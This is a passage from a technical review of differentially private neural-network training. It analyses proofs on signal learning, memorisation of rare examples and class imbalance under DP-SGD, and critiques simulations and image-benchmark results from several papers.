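nε·SNR² ≥ 2m^(3/2)·√log(2/δ),

again with constants set to one. Halving ε therefore requires an SNR larger by a factor of √2. The repaired condition from Ding and colleagues' proof, for the largest starting weights it allows, is nε·SNR^q ≥ 1. In both, the number of examples appears multiplied by ε, and a stronger signal has to make up for a smaller privacy budget. Shi and colleagues' noisy network needs a weaker signal than ordinary gradient descent that starts on the flat part, for which the limit is n^(−1/q), or 0.1 in the example. But if ordinary gradient descent starts past the threshold, the same argument requires an SNR of only about 1/√n, or 0.001, compared with 0.016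 for private training at ε = 1.

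## Proofs for clipped training on unequal classes and rare examples

In the models of Ding and colleagues and Shi and colleagues, every example carries the same signal and all classes are the same size. Neither analysis includes clipping or batches. Two analyses from 2026 include both and examine which examples privacy harms most. Xu and Chen study groups that differ in size and in how visible their features are. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, study unusual examples that a network can recognise only by using memorised data noise. Both analyses use the ordinary ReLU, so privacy noise cannot help as it does in Shi and colleagues' model.

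### Common and rare features

Xu and Chen give each of two classes a common feature and a rare one. Most pictures of cars, for instance, might show the wheels, while a few show only the headlights. Each example again consists of a feature patch and a data-noise patch, and the four feature vectors are perpendicular to one another.

Examples with the same class and feature form a group. Three numbers describe a group whose feature is the vector u:

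- its share γ of the data,
- its feature-to-noise ratio F = ‖u‖/σ_b, which compares the feature with the privacy noise and therefore depends on the privacy budget, unlike the SNR,
- its clipping factor Λ = C/(‖u‖ + σ_p√d), which is roughly how much clipping shrinks the group's gradients when the limit C is low.

With high probability, the test loss on the group is at most of order

e^(−ηΛγ‖u‖²T/m) · L₀ + 1/(√n·γΛ) + m/(γΛF),

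where L₀ is the loss before training. The first part is what the network has yet to learn, the second is the error from a finite sample, and the third is due to privacy. (The printed theorem leaves out the learning rate η, but the proof has it.)

The privacy part comes from comparing two effects of a single step. The group's examples raise the output for the correct class by about (1 − p)ηγΛ‖u‖²/m, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. Privacy noise changes the output by about ησ_b‖u‖. Progress is guaranteed only until the two effects are equal, when 1 − p is about m/(γΛF).

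The proof also multiplies the privacy part by 1 + 1/SNR, a factor that the theorem drops. The factor arises because privacy noise also has an inner product with the data noise of a new example. At an SNR of 0.2 it is 6. The stated conditions require the feature to be longer than σ_p, but removing the factor would require the feature to be about as long as σ_p√d. The proof's sampling part likewise contains 1/√(n·SNR⁴·d), which determines whether ordinary training succeeds in the theorem of Kou and colleagues.

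Xu and Chen also prove a lower bound on the expected test loss. Its privacy part is of order

ηdσ_p²/(γF²),

again with the η that the printed version omits. Without η, the printed lower bound would exceed the printed upper bound in high enough dimensions.

Both bounds on the loss rise as F gets smaller, but halving F doubles the privacy part of the upper bound and quadruples that of the lower bound. They differ because the upper bound counts the noise at every step as harmful, although about half of all draws push the output in the right direction. The lower bound averages over the draws, so the helpful and harmful effects cancel and only the variance of the noise remains.

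### Stopping times for groups of different size

At a fixed budget, σ_b equals zC/n with z = √(T/(2ρ)). The clipping limit C appears in both Λ and σ_b and cancels. Including the missing factor, the privacy part becomes

m(1 + 1/SNR)² · √(T/(2ρ))/(γn).

It grows as √T, while the part still to be learned falls exponentially, so one stopping time minimizes the bound. The denominator γn is the number of training examples in the group.

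Suppose a training set has 50,000 examples, 40,000 with a common feature and 10,000 with a rare one of the same length. The SNR is 1 and m is 10. The privacy parameters are ε = 3.2 and δ = 10⁻⁵, so ρ is 0.2. Suppose also that the learning rate makes the first part fall at a rate of 0.01γ per step. With all constants set to one and the sampling part left out, the bounds are as follows.

| Steps T | Common feature: unlearned + privacy | Rare feature: unlearned + privacy |
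|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.094 + 0.025 = 0.119 | 0.420 + 0.100 = 0.520 |
| 650 | 0.004 + 0.040 = 0.044 | 0.189 + 0.161 = 0.350 |
| 1,400 | 0.000 + 0.059 = 0.059 | 0.042 + 0.237 = 0.279 |
| 4,000 | 0.000 + 0.100 = 0.100 | 0.000 + 0.400 = 0.400 |

Each row is a separate run with its own noise level. The bound for the common feature is lowest at about 650 steps, and the bound for the rare feature is lowest at about 1,400. Minimising the average over all examples gives about 1,000 steps, which is too many for the common group and too few for the rare one. The rare group also has four times the privacy error at every T, because only a quarter as many examples contribute to learning its feature.

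Xu and Chen name three causes of unequal accuracy: weak features, small groups, and heavier clipping of groups with long gradients. The clipping effect is limited in their own model. Data noise has the same strength in every group, so a group can have longer gradients only if its feature is longer. The product ΛF, which determines the privacy part, equals

(C/σ_b) · SNR/(1 + SNR),

and this still rises with the length of the feature. Clipping reduces the advantage of a strong feature without reversing it. In real data, where some groups may simply have noisier images, clipping could do more harm.

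To prove that the rare group's loss is higher, its lower bound must exceed the common group's upper bound. A higher upper bound is not enough. If the features are equally long, the permitted learning rates allow such a proof only when the common group outnumbers the rare one by more than about m to one. Xu and Chen do not make this comparison. They cite a stronger result from 2022 by Sanyal, Hu and Yang, who showed that no algorithm can be accurate, private and fair at once on one kind of long-tailed data. That analysis lets the number of training examples go to infinity.

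### The assumption that the network is never perfect

Both 2026 analyses assume that the loss on every test example stays above some constant s > 0 throughout training. For s = 0.1, the probability p that the network gives to the correct label can never exceed about 90%. The proofs need this assumption because the gradient contains the factor 1 − p, which approaches zero as the network becomes confident. Bounding the loss keeps this factor above 1 − e^(−s), so the network keeps learning at a steady rate.

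The assumption requires a single positive lower bound on the loss of every test example. Xu and Chen call it mild because random privacy noise makes a loss of exactly zero unlikely. However, the cross-entropy loss they use is never exactly zero for finite weights, with or without privacy, and a common lower bound is a much stronger requirement. It cannot strictly hold with Gaussian data noise, which produces arbitrarily long patches with some small probability. Some of these patches favour the correct label, and lengthening such a patch raises the network's confidence without limit, bringing the loss arbitrarily close to zero.

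The assumption also implies a test loss of at least s, so the upper bound can never establish a loss below s. Choosing a tiny s does not help, because the guaranteed rate of learning is proportional to s and the privacy part of the bound grows as 1/s. Write the privacy part as P/s, where P does not depend on s. The bound is at least as large as both s and P/s, so it is at least √P. For the common feature at 650 steps, P is 0.04, so the proof cannot guarantee a loss below about 0.2. The lower bound has a similar weakness, because it adds information only where it exceeds the minimum loss that the assumption already implies.

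To obtain exponential decay, the proof replaces 1 − p with a multiple of the loss. Since 1 − p is at most 1 and the loss can be arbitrarily large, this step also requires an upper limit on the loss, which the assumption does not provide.

The assumption also rules out gradients shrinking late in training, which is the usual reason for early stopping, so the proofs are a poor guide to exactly when to stop.

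### Public pre-training when the features shift

Xu and Chen also consider a network that trains on public data without privacy and then on private data with DP-SGD. Each class now has one feature, and both features have the same length. In the private data, the features are rotated by an angle θ:

u₁′ = cos θ · u₁ + sin θ · u₂ and u₂′ = cos θ · u₂ − sin θ · u₁.

They assume that pre-training has aligned the filters of each class with its public feature. Write a for the output this produces on that feature. For a private example of class 1, the correct output is then a·cos θ and the wrong one a·sin θ. For class 2 the wrong output is zero, because the inner product is negative and the ReLU removes it. Ignoring data noise, the loss at the start of private training is

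½ log(1 + e^(−a cos θ)) + ½ log(1 + e^(−a(cos θ − sin θ))).

For a = 5, this loss is 0.007 without rotation, 0.04 at 22.5°, 0.36 at 45° and 1.03 at 60°. An untrained network with random weights and outputs near zero has a loss of 0.69, so the pre-trained network starts with a higher loss than the untrained one when the rotation exceeds about 53°.

This starting loss replaces L₀ in the bound, which is otherwise unchanged. Pre-training therefore helps by reducing the number of steps, which means less privacy noise at a fixed privacy budget. If the unlearned part has to fall to 0.05, at 22.5° it is already that low before private training begins. At 45° the network still needs three quarters as many steps as training from scratch, and the privacy part is only 13% smaller.

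Pre-training hurts at large angles because the new feature of class 1 resembles the old feature of class 2, so the classes get confused. If the private features were perpendicular to both public ones, the pre-trained filters would not respond to them. The starting loss would again be 0.69, and pre-training would neither help nor hurt. Which case applies depends on how the public and private data are related, and a rotation by one angle is a very simple description of that relationship.

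### Why rare examples may have to be memorised

In the Xu and Chen model, even a rare feature appears in many training examples. Feldman, in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), considers examples so unusual that the training set contains only one or a few of their kind. An algorithm memorises a training example's label if the trained model predicts that label but would be unlikely to do so if the example were left out of training. Feldman argues that reaching close-to-optimal test error may require memorising labels, because large image and text datasets have a long tail of rare kinds.

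Suppose that 20% of a ten-class dataset consists of 10,000 rare kinds, each making up one example in 50,000. In a training set of 50,000, about 37% of these kinds appear exactly once, so about 7.4% of all test examples belong to a kind with a single training example. If the labels of different kinds are unrelated, that training example is the only evidence about its kind's label. A network can then do better than guessing on these test examples only if it memorises the training example and applies it to similar ones.

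Differential privacy limits how much a single training example can help. Without the example, the network picks the right label 10% of the time on average. At ε = 1, including it can raise this to at most 27%, since the chance of any outcome grows by a factor of at most e (plus the negligible δ). However it is trained, the private network must therefore misclassify at least 73% of these test examples, or 5.4% of the whole test set.

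Noisy training limits the influence of a single example more than the (ε, δ) inequality suggests. At ε = 3.2, the inequality hardly constrains the network, since it allows up to 96% accuracy in guessing whether an example was in the training data. But over 1,000 steps at a noise multiplier of 50, one example's gradients can directly move the weights by at most √1,000/50, or 0.63, standard deviations of the accumulated privacy noise. The combined gradients of thousands of examples that share a feature can move the weights much further.

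The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cites experiments on images and text that support this theory, but finds it unclear how well the theoretical setting represents typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further than Feldman and argues that memorised rare examples also help with new combinations of rare features.

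### Data noise that depends on the class

In most of the models so far, data noise has nothing to do with the label, so memorising it is useless. In Zhang and colleagues' model, data noise depends on the class. An example in class y has data noise ξ = A_yζ, where ζ is a random vector with independent entries of variance 1 and A_y is a fixed matrix that determines the directions in which the class's data noise is strong. For instance, pictures of boats tend to have watery backgrounds, although no two backgrounds are the same.

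The distribution of ζ is symmetric around zero, so the average data noise is zero in every class and a linear classifier could not use it. A ReLU network can use it because filters that have memorised backgrounds of boats point in the directions typical of boats. The background of a new boat has large inner products with these filters, some positive and some negative, and the ReLU keeps the positive ones. Filters for other classes respond less to this background.

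Let N_kj be the typical size of the inner product between the data noise of a new example in class k and that of a training example in class j. The contributions of n_j memorised examples have random signs, so they add up to about √n_j·N_kj. Zhang and colleagues call

√n_k·N_kk/(√n_j·N_kj)

the noise correlation ratio. With equal classes and the same data noise in each, it is 1, and memorised data noise says nothing about the label. Above 1, memorisation favours the correct class.

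The definition of long-tailed examples uses a network trained without privacy. For a filter w of that network, the inner product w·ξ has standard deviation ‖A_yᵀw‖ across examples. An example is long-tailed if its inner product is at least L standard deviations above zero. With Gaussian data noise and L = 3, about one example in 740 is long-tailed for a given filter.

### How clipping and privacy noise suppress memorisation

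The main theorem bounds the test error by exponentials that shrink as a certain margin grows. Apart from logarithmic factors, the margin is

- n_kΛ‖u‖² − nσ_b‖u‖ for all examples of class k, which the network recognises by their signal u,
- L√n_k·ΛN_kk − nσ_b‖ξ‖ for long-tailed examples, which it recognises by their data noise.

In both cases the bound divides the margin by the random response of the other classes' filters, which privacy noise increases.

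Clipping multiplies the learned part by Λ, which here is C/(‖u‖ + ‖A_k‖_F), where ‖A_k‖_F is the typical length of the data noise. Because clipping shrinks an example's whole gradient, it slows the learning of the signal and the memorisation of that example's data noise equally. Clipping alone therefore resembles a lower learning rate. Privacy noise usually disrupts memorisation more than signal learning, because its effect on a patch is proportional to the patch's length and the data noise is usually much longer than the signal.

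Suppose each of two classes has 5,000 examples, and the data noise of each class has variance 1 in 5,000 directions of its own. With L = 3 and ‖u‖² = 3, the learned parts of the two margins both equal 15,000Λ. At a noise multiplier of 50, privacy noise subtracts about 6,300Λ from the margin for the signal and 256,000Λ from the margin for long-tailed examples, so the bound for long-tailed examples becomes useless.

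These figures exaggerate the loss, because the proof adds up the noise over T steps as if every draw pointed the same way. Independent draws partly cancel, which reduces both subtractions by a factor of √T. With this correction, the signal would lose about 1% of its margin after 1,000 steps, and the memorised data noise would lose about half. However, the theorem requires each class's data noise to spread over at least on the order of n² directions, far more than in this example. With that many directions, the memorised data noise would lose its entire margin even after the correction.

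With the correction, the number of steps T also drops out, as it did in the rough calculation in the first section. Zhang and colleagues infer that more steps reduce accuracy because σ_b must grow as √T at a fixed budget, but they leave out the cancellation, which removes exactly this factor of √T.

The claim that long-tailed examples have a higher test error under privacy rests on comparing two upper bounds, so it is a plausible explanation but not a proof. The bound for long-tailed examples also ignores their signal. If that signal is strong enough, a private network should classify them correctly without help from data noise. The definition of long-tailed examples also selects those on which memorisation worked especially well in a particular non-private network, so any other way of training is likely to do worse on them.

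These examples also differ somewhat from Feldman's. Their data noise is an extreme case of a pattern that thousands of training examples in the same class share. Feldman's rare kinds of example resemble almost nothing else in the training set, so they are even harder to learn privately.

### When suppressing memorisation helps

The noise correlation ratio connects these results with the earlier ones. In the data of Cao and colleagues and Shi and colleagues, memorised data noise adds only random error on new examples, so suppressing it during training does not raise test error, provided the network still learns the signal. In the data of Zhang and colleagues, the noise carries information about the label, so suppressing it does harm, especially where the signal is too weak to replace that information.

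Unequal class sizes make memorisation riskier for the smaller class. If one class has 9,000 examples and another 1,000, the larger class has nine times as many memorised vectors, and their combined response is about three times as strong. Memorisation therefore helps the smaller class only if the data noise in its examples is more than three times as similar within the class as it is to the data noise in the larger class. Otherwise, memorised data noise pushes examples of the smaller class towards the wrong label, so a small class may gain from suppressing memorisation even when its data noise is somewhat informative.

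A training algorithm cannot easily memorise only the useful examples. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, points out that a mislabelled example looks statistically the same during training as a useful example of a rare kind. DP-SGD limits the influence of both in the same way, which protects the network from wrong labels but also prevents it from learning rare kinds that appear only once.

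## Simulations with a known signal-to-noise ratio

All four analyses of feature learning under privacy include simulations on artificial data, in which the experimenter sets the lengths of the signal and the data noise. Each includes settings that its theorems do not cover, so the simulations can show whether the predicted effects also appear there.

### Signal learning at three privacy budgets

Ding and colleagues trained their network with 10 filters per class, the activation function max(0, z)³ and inputs of dimension 1,000. The starting weights had a standard deviation of 0.001, and training took 500 full-batch steps at a learning rate of 0.01. They compared ordinary gradient descent with noisy gradient descent at three values of ε, with δ = 10⁻⁵. At each step they recorded the largest inner product between any filter and the signal, and the largest between any filter and the data noise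 of any training example. The table gives the larger of the two in each run.

| SNR | Ordinary training | ε = 5 | ε = 1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | data noise | data noise | data noise | data noise |
| 0.6 | signal | signal | signal | no clear lead for the signal |
| 3 | signal | not run | not run | signal |

At an SNR of 0.6, the private runs with ε = 5 and ε = 1 closely followed ordinary training. At ε = 0.2, the data noise no longer stayed below the signal, but raising the SNR to 3 brought it back below. Ding and colleagues conclude that stronger privacy requires a stronger signal.

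However, the same pattern could arise without memorisation. The recorded inner products include the accumulated privacy noise, which changes each product in proportion to the length of the patch. At an SNR of 0.6, the data noise is 1.7 times as long as the signal, so the privacy noise changes the data-noise products more. The maximum for data noise also covers many more products, one for each filter and training example. At an SNR of 3, the data noise is only a third as long as the signal, so the signal products change more. Strong enough privacy noise would therefore tend to make the data-noise maximum larger at 0.6 and the signal maximum larger at 3, even if the network learned nothing. A run with the privacy noise but without the gradient would show how much of the change comes from this effect.

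At an SNR of 0.2 and ε = 0.2, filters responded more strongly to the data noise of examples from the opposite class than they did without privacy. Ding and colleagues interpret this as amplified memorisation, but random movement of the filters could also explain it, since that would increase the largest of these responses.

The runs do not measure test error, which can be low even when a network has memorised a lot. In 1,000 dimensions, a memorised vector's inner product with the data noise of a new example is only about 1/√1,000, or 3%, as large as its inner product with the data noise of the memorised example. A data-noise curve above the signal curve therefore does not imply that the network misclassifies new examples.

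A comparison with the theorem would also need the number of training examples and the length of the signal, but Ding and colleagues give neither in their description of the setup. With a signal of length 1, the formula for T_signal gives about a million steps, 2,000 times as many as they ran. Either the signal was longer than about 13, or the recorded inner products were still tiny when training ended.

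### Noisy gradient descent at low signal-to-noise ratios

Shi and colleagues measured test accuracy while varying only the standard deviation of the data noise, σ_p. They used 1,000 training examples in 2,000 dimensions, 100 filters per class, a signal of length 1 and a learning rate of 0.1. The private runs added privacy noise with σ_b = 0.01.

| σ_p | SNR | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, noisy training |
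|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.22 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.3 | 0.07 | 95% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 75% | 95% |

Training loss fell quickly in all six runs. At σ_p = 0.3, the noisy run's test loss was about 0.2 lower than ordinary training's, and at σ_p = 0.5 it stayed below 0.2. Privacy noise reduced test error from 25% to 5% where the signal was weakest, as Shi and colleagues had predicted.

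Ordinary training reached an accuracy of 75%, whereas the theory suggests about 50% for a network that has only memorised data noise, so the network had evidently learned part of the signal. At an SNR of 0.22 it learned the signal almost perfectly, but the network of Ding and colleagues learned the data noise more than the signal at nearly the same ratio. The outcome therefore depends not only on the SNR but also on the number of examples, the activation function and the starting weights.

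For the weakest signal, the proof's formula, SNR/√(ηm³), gives a σ_b of about 0.00014 with constants set to one. Training worked with 70 times as much noise. That amount is close to the 0.014 expected if about half of the filters are active instead of one per class, which supports the suspicion that the factor m³ in the proof's privacy bound is too large.

### The privacy budget of these runs

Shi and colleagues do not report ε for their simulations, but we can calculate it from their privacy lemma, which also gave us the formula for ρ in the first section. Each step adds 0.0062, 0.054 and 0.15 to ρ for the three levels of data noise. The budget also depends on the number of steps, which they do not state. The stopping time in their theorem, m/(η‖μ‖²), would be about 1,000 steps. For δ = 10⁻⁵ and the best λ, the lemma gives the following values of ε.

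| σ_p | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 24 |
| 0.3 | 22 | 106 |
| 0.5 | 42 | 236 |

In the setting where privacy noise helped most, ε would be 236 after 1,000 steps, which is no meaningful privacy guarantee. It would be 2.9 after a single step and would reach 10 by the tenth.

The lemma overestimates what a typical example reveals because it assumes that the loss has a slope of 1 and that every filter responds fully to both patches. At the start of training, the slope is about 1/2 and about half of the filters respond to a given example's data noise. Inserting these values reduces ρ by a factor of about 24. Even if this reduction held throughout training, 1,000 steps at σ_p = 0.5 would give an ε of about 24. The simulation therefore shows that Gaussian gradient noise can improve test accuracy, but not that it does so at a useful privacy budget.

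More data would lower the privacy budget ε, because ρ falls as 1/n². With the same σ_b and 1,000 steps, ε at the highest data noise would fall to 8 with about 12,000 examples and to 1 with about 87,000. But more data also helps ordinary training. For an activation function with q = 3, n·SNR^q would be 1.1 with 12,000 examples and 7.8 with 87,000, so ordinary gradient descent should start to learn the signal too, and the advantage of privacy noise could disappear before the budget becomes strict. With q = 6, n·SNR^q would still be far below one, and the advantage could persist. Shi and colleagues do not state which q, threshold h or scale of starting weights they used.

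### A simpler classifier on the same data

A classifier without hidden filters provides a comparison. It multiplies both patches of every training example by the example's label and adds up the results. The sum contains the signal 1,000 times, plus 1,000 data-noise vectors with random signs. To classify a new example, the classifier takes the inner product of this sum with each of the example's patches and predicts the sign of the total. At σ_p = 0.5, the signal contributes 1,000 in the right direction, and the data noise contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of 354. Without privacy noise, the classifier is therefore right about 99.8% of the time, and it needs no training steps beyond the sum.

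The method also works with differential privacy. Each example adds a vector of length about 22.4 to the sum, so clipping at that length changes little. For ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, releasing the sum once requires a noise multiplier of 0.69. The privacy noise disturbs the prediction by a further 346, and the expected accuracy is about 98%, compared with 95% for the noisy network, with a fraction of that network's privacy loss. At ε = 1 the accuracy would fall to about 66%.

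Ordinary gradient descent therefore reached only 75% accuracy because of this particular network and its training settings, not because the data were too hard. Privacy noise partly corrected the problem. According to the proof, the noise helps by moving filters off the flat part of the activation function. Two control runs would test this explanation: ordinary gradient descent with larger starting weights, and both methods with an ordinary ReLU. If the explanation is right, the advantage of privacy noise should disappear in either case.

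### When privacy noise starts to cause errors

Xu and Chen looked for the level of privacy noise at which accuracy begins to fall. They trained their ReLU network on two classes of 100 examples each, with features of equal length, and varied the feature length from 0 to 21 and the privacy noise σ_b from 0 to 4. The data noise was very weak (σ_p = 0.02). The clipping limit was 2, each class had 32 filters, and they averaged the results over three random seeds. As the privacy noise grew, accuracy stayed high up to a certain point and then fell sharply.

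This is expected when noise disturbs a classifier with a clear margin. Suppose the signal contributes 1 to the output in the right direction, and the noise adds a random amount with standard deviation r. The error rate is practically zero at r = 0.2, 2.3% at 0.5, 16% at 1 and 31% at 2. Noise has almost no effect on accuracy until it becomes comparable to the signal, although the test loss can rise at lower noise levels because the network's margins vary more.

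Clipping probably had little effect in these runs. At the start of training, an example's gradient has a length of about ‖u‖/(2√m), which is 1.9 for the longest feature, below the clipping limit of 2. The simulation therefore mainly tests the effect of the feature-to-noise ratio, not how clipping changes that effect.

Some of the noise levels correspond to strict privacy budgets. Xu and Chen do not report ε for this simulation, but for 100 full-batch steps, ε = 8 corresponds to a σ_b of about 0.07 and ε = 1 to about 0.5. Most of the σ_b range, which extends to 4, would then have ε below 1. Longer training would need more noise to meet the same budget.

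In another simulation, they used groups that differed in both feature strength and size. They used 450 training examples with patches of dimension 100, data noise with σ_p = 0.2, and 32 filters per class. They trained for 20 epochs with batches of 128, or about 70 steps. The last column of the table gives the privacy part of their upper bound for each group, relative to its value for the group with the strongest feature. It includes the factor that the printed theorem omits.

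| Group | Share of data | Feature length | SNR | Relative privacy part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1, common feature | 44% | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Class 1, rare feature | 22% | 2 | 1 | 3.6 |
| Class 2, common feature | 22% | 1.5 | 0.75 | 4.8 |
| Class 2, rare feature | 11% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 44 |

Test loss generally rose with σ_b. Groups with longer features had lower loss, and the gaps between groups widened as the noise increased. This ordering of the groups agrees with the bound. But feature length and group size mostly change together, so we cannot separate their effects from these results. Only the two groups with 22% of the data have the same size, and they belong to classes of different sizes. Giving all groups features of the same length and changing only their shares of the data would isolate the effect of group size.

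### Data noise that reveals the class

Zhang and colleagues tested whether private training prevents a network from using data noise that depends on the class. They generated 500 training and 500 test examples, each with 1,000 dimensions, from five classes of equal size. They varied the signal length from 0 to 3.8 and the noise correlation ratio, which measures how strongly memorised data noise favours the correct class, from 0 to 1,400. The private runs used DP-SGD with ε = 8, δ = 10⁻⁵, a clipping limit of 1, a learning rate of 0.002 and 20 epochs with batches of 256.

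Without privacy, accuracy rose with both the signal length and the correlation ratio, and a high ratio was enough for high accuracy even with almost no signal. The privately trained network was nearly perfect when the signal was strong but much less accurate when it was weak, whatever the correlation ratio. Results were similar for Gaussian and uniform data noise. In one run with a signal of length 0.5 and a ratio of 1,400, ordinary training produced similar inner products with the signal and the data noise. Private training made the inner product with the data noise much smaller, and at times negative.

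The results agree with the prediction that private training suppresses the use of data noise, but it is less clear that they concern memorisation. To change the correlation ratio, Zhang and colleagues varied the strength of the data noise in one direction per class and fixed it at 0.5 in the others. If the classes share those other directions, a ratio of 1,400 requires a standard deviation of at least about 100 in the varied direction. Almost all of the data noise in a class then lies along one line, with a random sign and size. A ReLU network can recognise the class by learning this line from all 100 of its training examples, without memorising any one of them. Results from this task are weak evidence about rare examples that resemble nothing else in the training set, and the accuracy maps do not separate long-tailed examples from the rest.

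The runs also don't show that privacy noise caused the failure. Twenty epochs amount to about 40 steps. Because clipping limits the average gradient to a length of 1, the gradients can move the weights by at most about 40 × 0.002, or 0.08, in total. With PyTorch's default starting weights, which Zhang and colleagues used, this is around 1% of the length of the initial weight vector. Ordinary training without clipping has no such limit, and long data-noise vectors produce large gradients. The private network may therefore have stopped training before it could learn the informative direction. One run with clipping but no privacy noise, and another with a higher learning rate, would show how much slow training contributed to the failure.

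### How close the simulations come to the theorems

Every simulation is far from meeting at least one condition of the theorem it accompanies. The table sets unspecified constants to one and omits logarithms.

| Simulation | Condition in the theorem | Required | Used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Dimension at least m⁴n⁴ for q = 3 | over 10,000 for any n above one | 1,000 |
| Shi and colleagues | Dimension at least m⁴n² | 10¹⁴ | 2,000 |
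| Shi and colleagues, σ_p = 0.5 | Learning rate for ordinary training at most 1/(σ_p²d) | 0.002 | 0.1 |
| Xu and Chen, equal groups | Privacy noise σ_b no larger than σ_p | 0.02 | up to 4 |
| Zhang and colleagues, highest correlation | Data noise spread over many directions: Tr(AᵀA)/‖AᵀA‖_F at least n | 500 | about 1 |

Shi and colleagues call their simulation settings "milder" than the theoretical requirements and say that these settings still capture a network with more weights than it needs. But a simulation that doesn't meet the proof's conditions cannot confirm its formulas for the noise scale or the stopping time.

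The condition on σ_b excludes nearly all of the range in which Xu and Chen looked for the drop in accuracy. With 100 full-batch steps, noise of 0.02 would give an ε of about 36. Their theorem bounds the test loss, not the error rate, so it does not predict the sharp fall in accuracy that they observed.

The simulations mostly test the direction in which weaker signals, smaller ε or more privacy noise change the outcome, and do not measure how the threshold moves. The central condition in the theory of ordinary training, n·SNR^q ≥ 1, implies that with q = 3, eight times as many examples allow the SNR to be halved. Testing this requires runs at several training-set sizes, which none of the four papers reports for its artificial data. The corresponding test for private training would find the lowest SNR that still gives a low test error at each ε, with the starting weights, learning rate and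 number of steps tuned separately for the private and ordinary runs. It would also show whether the benefit that Shi and colleagues observed persists at an ε below 10.

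## Training runs on image benchmarks

Training runs on photographs can measure how much a given privacy budget lowers accuracy and which settings make the drop smaller, even though nobody knows a photograph's signal-to-noise ratio. Most runs use CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, or ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes. On both, accuracy depends most on whether the network starts from random weights or was pretrained on public images.

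### Training from scratch

Early private networks were less accurate than private classifiers trained on hand-designed image features. Tramèr and Boneh (2020), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*, used a ScatterNet, a fixed set of filters that respond to patterns at eight angles. The filters are not trained, so they use none of the privacy budget. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁵, a linear classifier on these features reached a test accuracy of 67.0%, and a small convolutional network on the same features reached 69.3%. The best earlier network trained directly on pixels reached 66.2% at ε = 7.53, and ScatterNet features matched that accuracy at ε = 2.6. The ScatterNet classifiers had more trainable weights than the networks they outperformed, so their advantage did not come from being smaller.

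Classifiers trained on ScatterNet features reach only about 71% accuracy at most, even without privacy. De, Berrada and colleagues (2022) instead trained Wide-ResNets, a standard kind of deep network, from random weights in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 for δ = 10⁻⁵.

| ε | ScatterNet features | 40-layer Wide-ResNet |
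|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.3% | 56.4% |
| 2 | 67.2% | 65.9% |
| 3 | 69.3% | 70.7% |
| 4 | – | 73.5% |
| 8 | – | 81.4% |
| No privacy | about 71% | over 95% |

The fixed features do better than the Wide-ResNet up to ε = 2 and worse from ε = 3. Each halving of ε between 8 and 1 raises the Wide-ResNet's test error by 28% to 42%. On ImageNet, De and colleagues reached only 32.4% accuracy from scratch at ε = 8 and δ = 8 × 10⁻⁷, but the best earlier result was 6.9% at ε = 13.2.

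The private networks also do poorly on their own training images. In a tuning run at ε = 8, the Wide-ResNet correctly classified 81.5% of its training images and 79.7% of the validation images. Unlike a network that has memorised data noise, it never fits its training set. De and colleagues found that changes that raised training accuracy usually raised test accuracy too. The higher test accuracy of ordinary training is therefore unsurprising. Privacy noise can lower test error in the way Shi and colleagues describe only where ordinary training has high test error because it memorises data noise.

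*End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) reports 82.96% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, compared with 56.4% for DP-SGD. The two figures are not directly comparable because the paper's method protects the training images but not their labels, which in a medical dataset might be the diagnoses. DP-SGD protects both.

### Settings at a fixed budget

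De and colleagues added one technique at a time to a 40-layer Wide-ResNet at ε = 8, retuning the learning rate and noise multiplier.

| Setting | Validation accuracy | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Batches of 256, no normalisation | 50.8% | 51.2% |
| + group normalisation | 66.3% | 67.9% |
| + batches of 4,096 | 70.0% | 73.4% |
| + weight standardisation | 71.2% | 74.7% |
| + 16 augmentations per image | 78.4% | 79.4% |
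| + weight averaging | 79.7% | 81.5% |

Deep image networks usually rescale their internal values using averages over the batch. Each image then affects the gradients of the others, so clipping cannot bound the influence of a single image. Group normalisation avoids this by rescaling each image's values separately. Weight standardisation applies a similar rescaling to the network's weights.

Augmentation means training on altered copies of an image, such as mirrored or cropped ones. Using one random copy per step made private training worse, probably because it made the gradients more variable. De and colleagues averaged the gradients of 16 copies of each image before clipping. Each image still contributes one clipped gradient, so the sensitivity and the privacy budget stay the same. Averaging the weights from different steps also uses no extra privacy budget, because the privacy guarantee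 already covers the weights at every step.

Raising the batch size from 256 to 16,384 increased the validation accuracy of a 16-layer Wide-ResNet by about eight points. The rule from the first section, that the noise on the averaged gradient does not depend on the batch size at a fixed ε and number of steps, fails for small batches. For 2,500 steps with batches of 256, it would give a noise multiplier of only 0.2 at ε = 8, which is too low to hide an example even in one of the 14 or so steps that include it. The actual multiplier must be higher, which makes the averaged gradient noisier. Larger batches avoid this problem and also reduce the random variation from sampling.

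Larger batches require more computation. Among large batches, the best number of training steps hardly changes as the batch size increases, so the number of passes through the data grows. De and colleagues suggest batches of about 2,048 on CIFAR-10 when computing power is limited.

**Number of steps.** De and colleagues varied the noise multiplier at ε = 8 with batches of 4,096, training until the privacy budget ran out and retuning the learning rate each time. Validation accuracy rose with the number of steps up to about 2,500, where the multiplier was about 3, and then fell. The run at that peak is equivalent to full-batch training at a multiplier of 33, for which the formula in the first section gives ε = 8.4, close to the budget of 8.

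Training accuracy peaked at the same point, so overfitting did not cause the decline. The more likely cause is that more steps require more noise per step, while the useful gradient shrinks late in training. The best number of steps was roughly proportional to ε. Halving ε therefore roughly halves the best number of steps, and the noise multiplier then has to rise by a factor of about 1.4, instead of 2 if the number of steps stayed the same.

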